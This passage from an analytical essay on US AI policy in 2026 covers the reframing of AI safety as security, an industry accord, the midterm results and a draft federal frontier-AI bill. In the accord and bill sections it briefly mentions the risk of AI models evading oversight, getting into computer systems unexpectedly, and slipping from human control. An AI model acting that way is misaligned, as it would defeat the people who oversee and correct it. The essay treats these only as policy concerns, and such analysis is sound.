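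Theories that explain policy change through ideas allowed for testing to return under another name, and it did. The Congressional Research Service describes the June order as part of a shift from AI safety to AI security, meaning protection against threats such as cyberattacks. The government disliked the word "safety", but it could ask for early access to models once the purpose was to defend networks.

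By the autumn some of the older concerns had returned too. In a memorandum of 5 June, Trump had told national-security agencies to ensure that the AI they adopt is "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable", terms that safety researchers would also use. Under the September accord, companies are to "monitor the alignment of models", meaning how well the models do what people intend, and ensure that they do not get into computer systems in unexpected ways (The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*). Biden's order had covered a similar danger, loss of human control.

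Hall's theory doesn't require a crisis of ideas for testing to return, because he reserved such crises for changes of goal. Officials adopted new tools after seeing that the existing ones could not cope with Mythos, which is roughly how he thought second-order change happens. The theory explains less well why the old functions returned when they did. Security language had been available since CAISI's renaming in June 2025, but the government did little new with it for most of a year, so Mythos seems to have prompted the return, rather than the change in language.

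Trump's use of "super intelligence" shows the risk of reading too much into official words. Researchers who feared losing control of AI had long used the term for machines far more capable than people. Trump used it as praise, and there is no sign that he adopted their fears.

### What the midterms changed

Democrats won control of both houses of Congress on 3 November 2026 (Miller 2026, in *Balance of power latest*). *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), an alert the law firm WilmerHale published two weeks later, gives them 256 House seats to the Republicans' 169, and 55 Senate seats to 44. These figures show a large Democratic win but are best treated as provisional, because they omit ten House seats and one Senate seat. The alert also dates them to 1 November, before the vote, evidently by mistake.

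On those numbers the Democrats would still be five votes short of the sixty that most Senate bills need, and 34 House votes and 12 Senate votes short of overriding a veto. They can't enact an AI law without Republicans or, in practice, without Trump. But from January 2027 they will control the committees, and so decide which bills get a hearing and which officials have to answer questions.

WilmerHale expects congressional committees to hold hearings and ask how CAISSI's mission has changed since its two renamings, which models it is evaluating, and whether changes in its leadership and staff have affected its independence. The hearings could reveal more about the framework than the September letter did, because committees can issue subpoenas. Five Democratic senators had written to the White House before the August meeting to ask how it judged models and why it had restricted Anthropic's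 exports.

Artificial intelligence became a prominent issue for the first time in this campaign. According to WilmerHale, candidates from both parties spoke about job losses, electricity bills that voters blamed on data centres, and children's use of chatbots. None of these issues involves testing models for hacking or weapons risks, and the super PACs funded by AI companies and their investors often avoided mentioning AI. New members of Congress therefore have a clear reason to act on AI, but voters have given them little indication of what to do about frontier models.

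Very little protects the 2026 measures from reversal. Trump or a successor could revoke Order 14409 as easily as Trump revoked Biden's order. Order 14409 came with no new money, and the Congressional Research Service notes that the Treasury had not specifically requested funds for the clearinghouse for 2027. Companies can abandon the accord, too. But they have accepted public deadlines, and WilmerHale advises them to make sure their voluntary commitments match what they tell Congress, regulators and state attorneys general.

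Ropes & Gray thinks voluntary schemes with many participants tend to become an expected standard of care. That is more likely for the accord than for the testing framework, because customers, insurers and courts can ask whether a company has hired an auditor, but they can't hold it to the framework's rules without having read them.

### Federal bills that could fix or override the rules

Congress could give federal testing a firmer legal basis, but the main proposals would also limit state laws. Two days after Trump signed the June order, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page draft of a Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. Two more members of each party joined them (Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026)). The White House's March outline for a national law had also favoured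 overriding state laws.

The draft would apply to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. They would have to publish a framework explaining how they decide whether a model poses a "catastrophic risk", which the draft defines as a foreseeable and material risk of killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in property damage. They would also have to explain how they protect model weights, handle serious incidents and manage the risk of a model evading oversight inside the company. Violations could cost up to $1 million a day. The draft is much closer to a binding safety rule than anything Trump signed in 2026.

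In exchange, the draft would stop states from regulating the development of AI models for three years, though they could still regulate how people use the models. Trahan's office said that the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois would become federal standards that state attorneys general could still enforce, but Roll Call found nothing in the text that distinguished "federalizing" a law from preempting it.

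Supporters of stricter rules were divided over the bargain. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised the draft's attention to catastrophic risk and loss of control but opposed preemption. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who leads Americans for Responsible Innovation, said the draft would turn a floor for state laws into a federal ceiling. His group had already run advertisements against preemption in Trahan's home state.

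Obernolte and Trahan released the text for comment before introducing it. By early December, no federal law had overridden the state frontier AI laws. Other members have proposed different rules, including a bipartisan FRONTIER Act in the House, which Gao mentions, and the Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act, H.R. 6356, which would require evaluation of certain models before deployment.

The midterms make a bargain like Obernolte and Trahan's harder for either party to avoid. Republicans who want preemption will need Democratic committee chairs to take up a bill, and Democrats who want binding duties will need Trump's signature. If Congress passed the draft in 2027 with its three-year limit unchanged, the ban on state laws would expire in 2030, under the next president.
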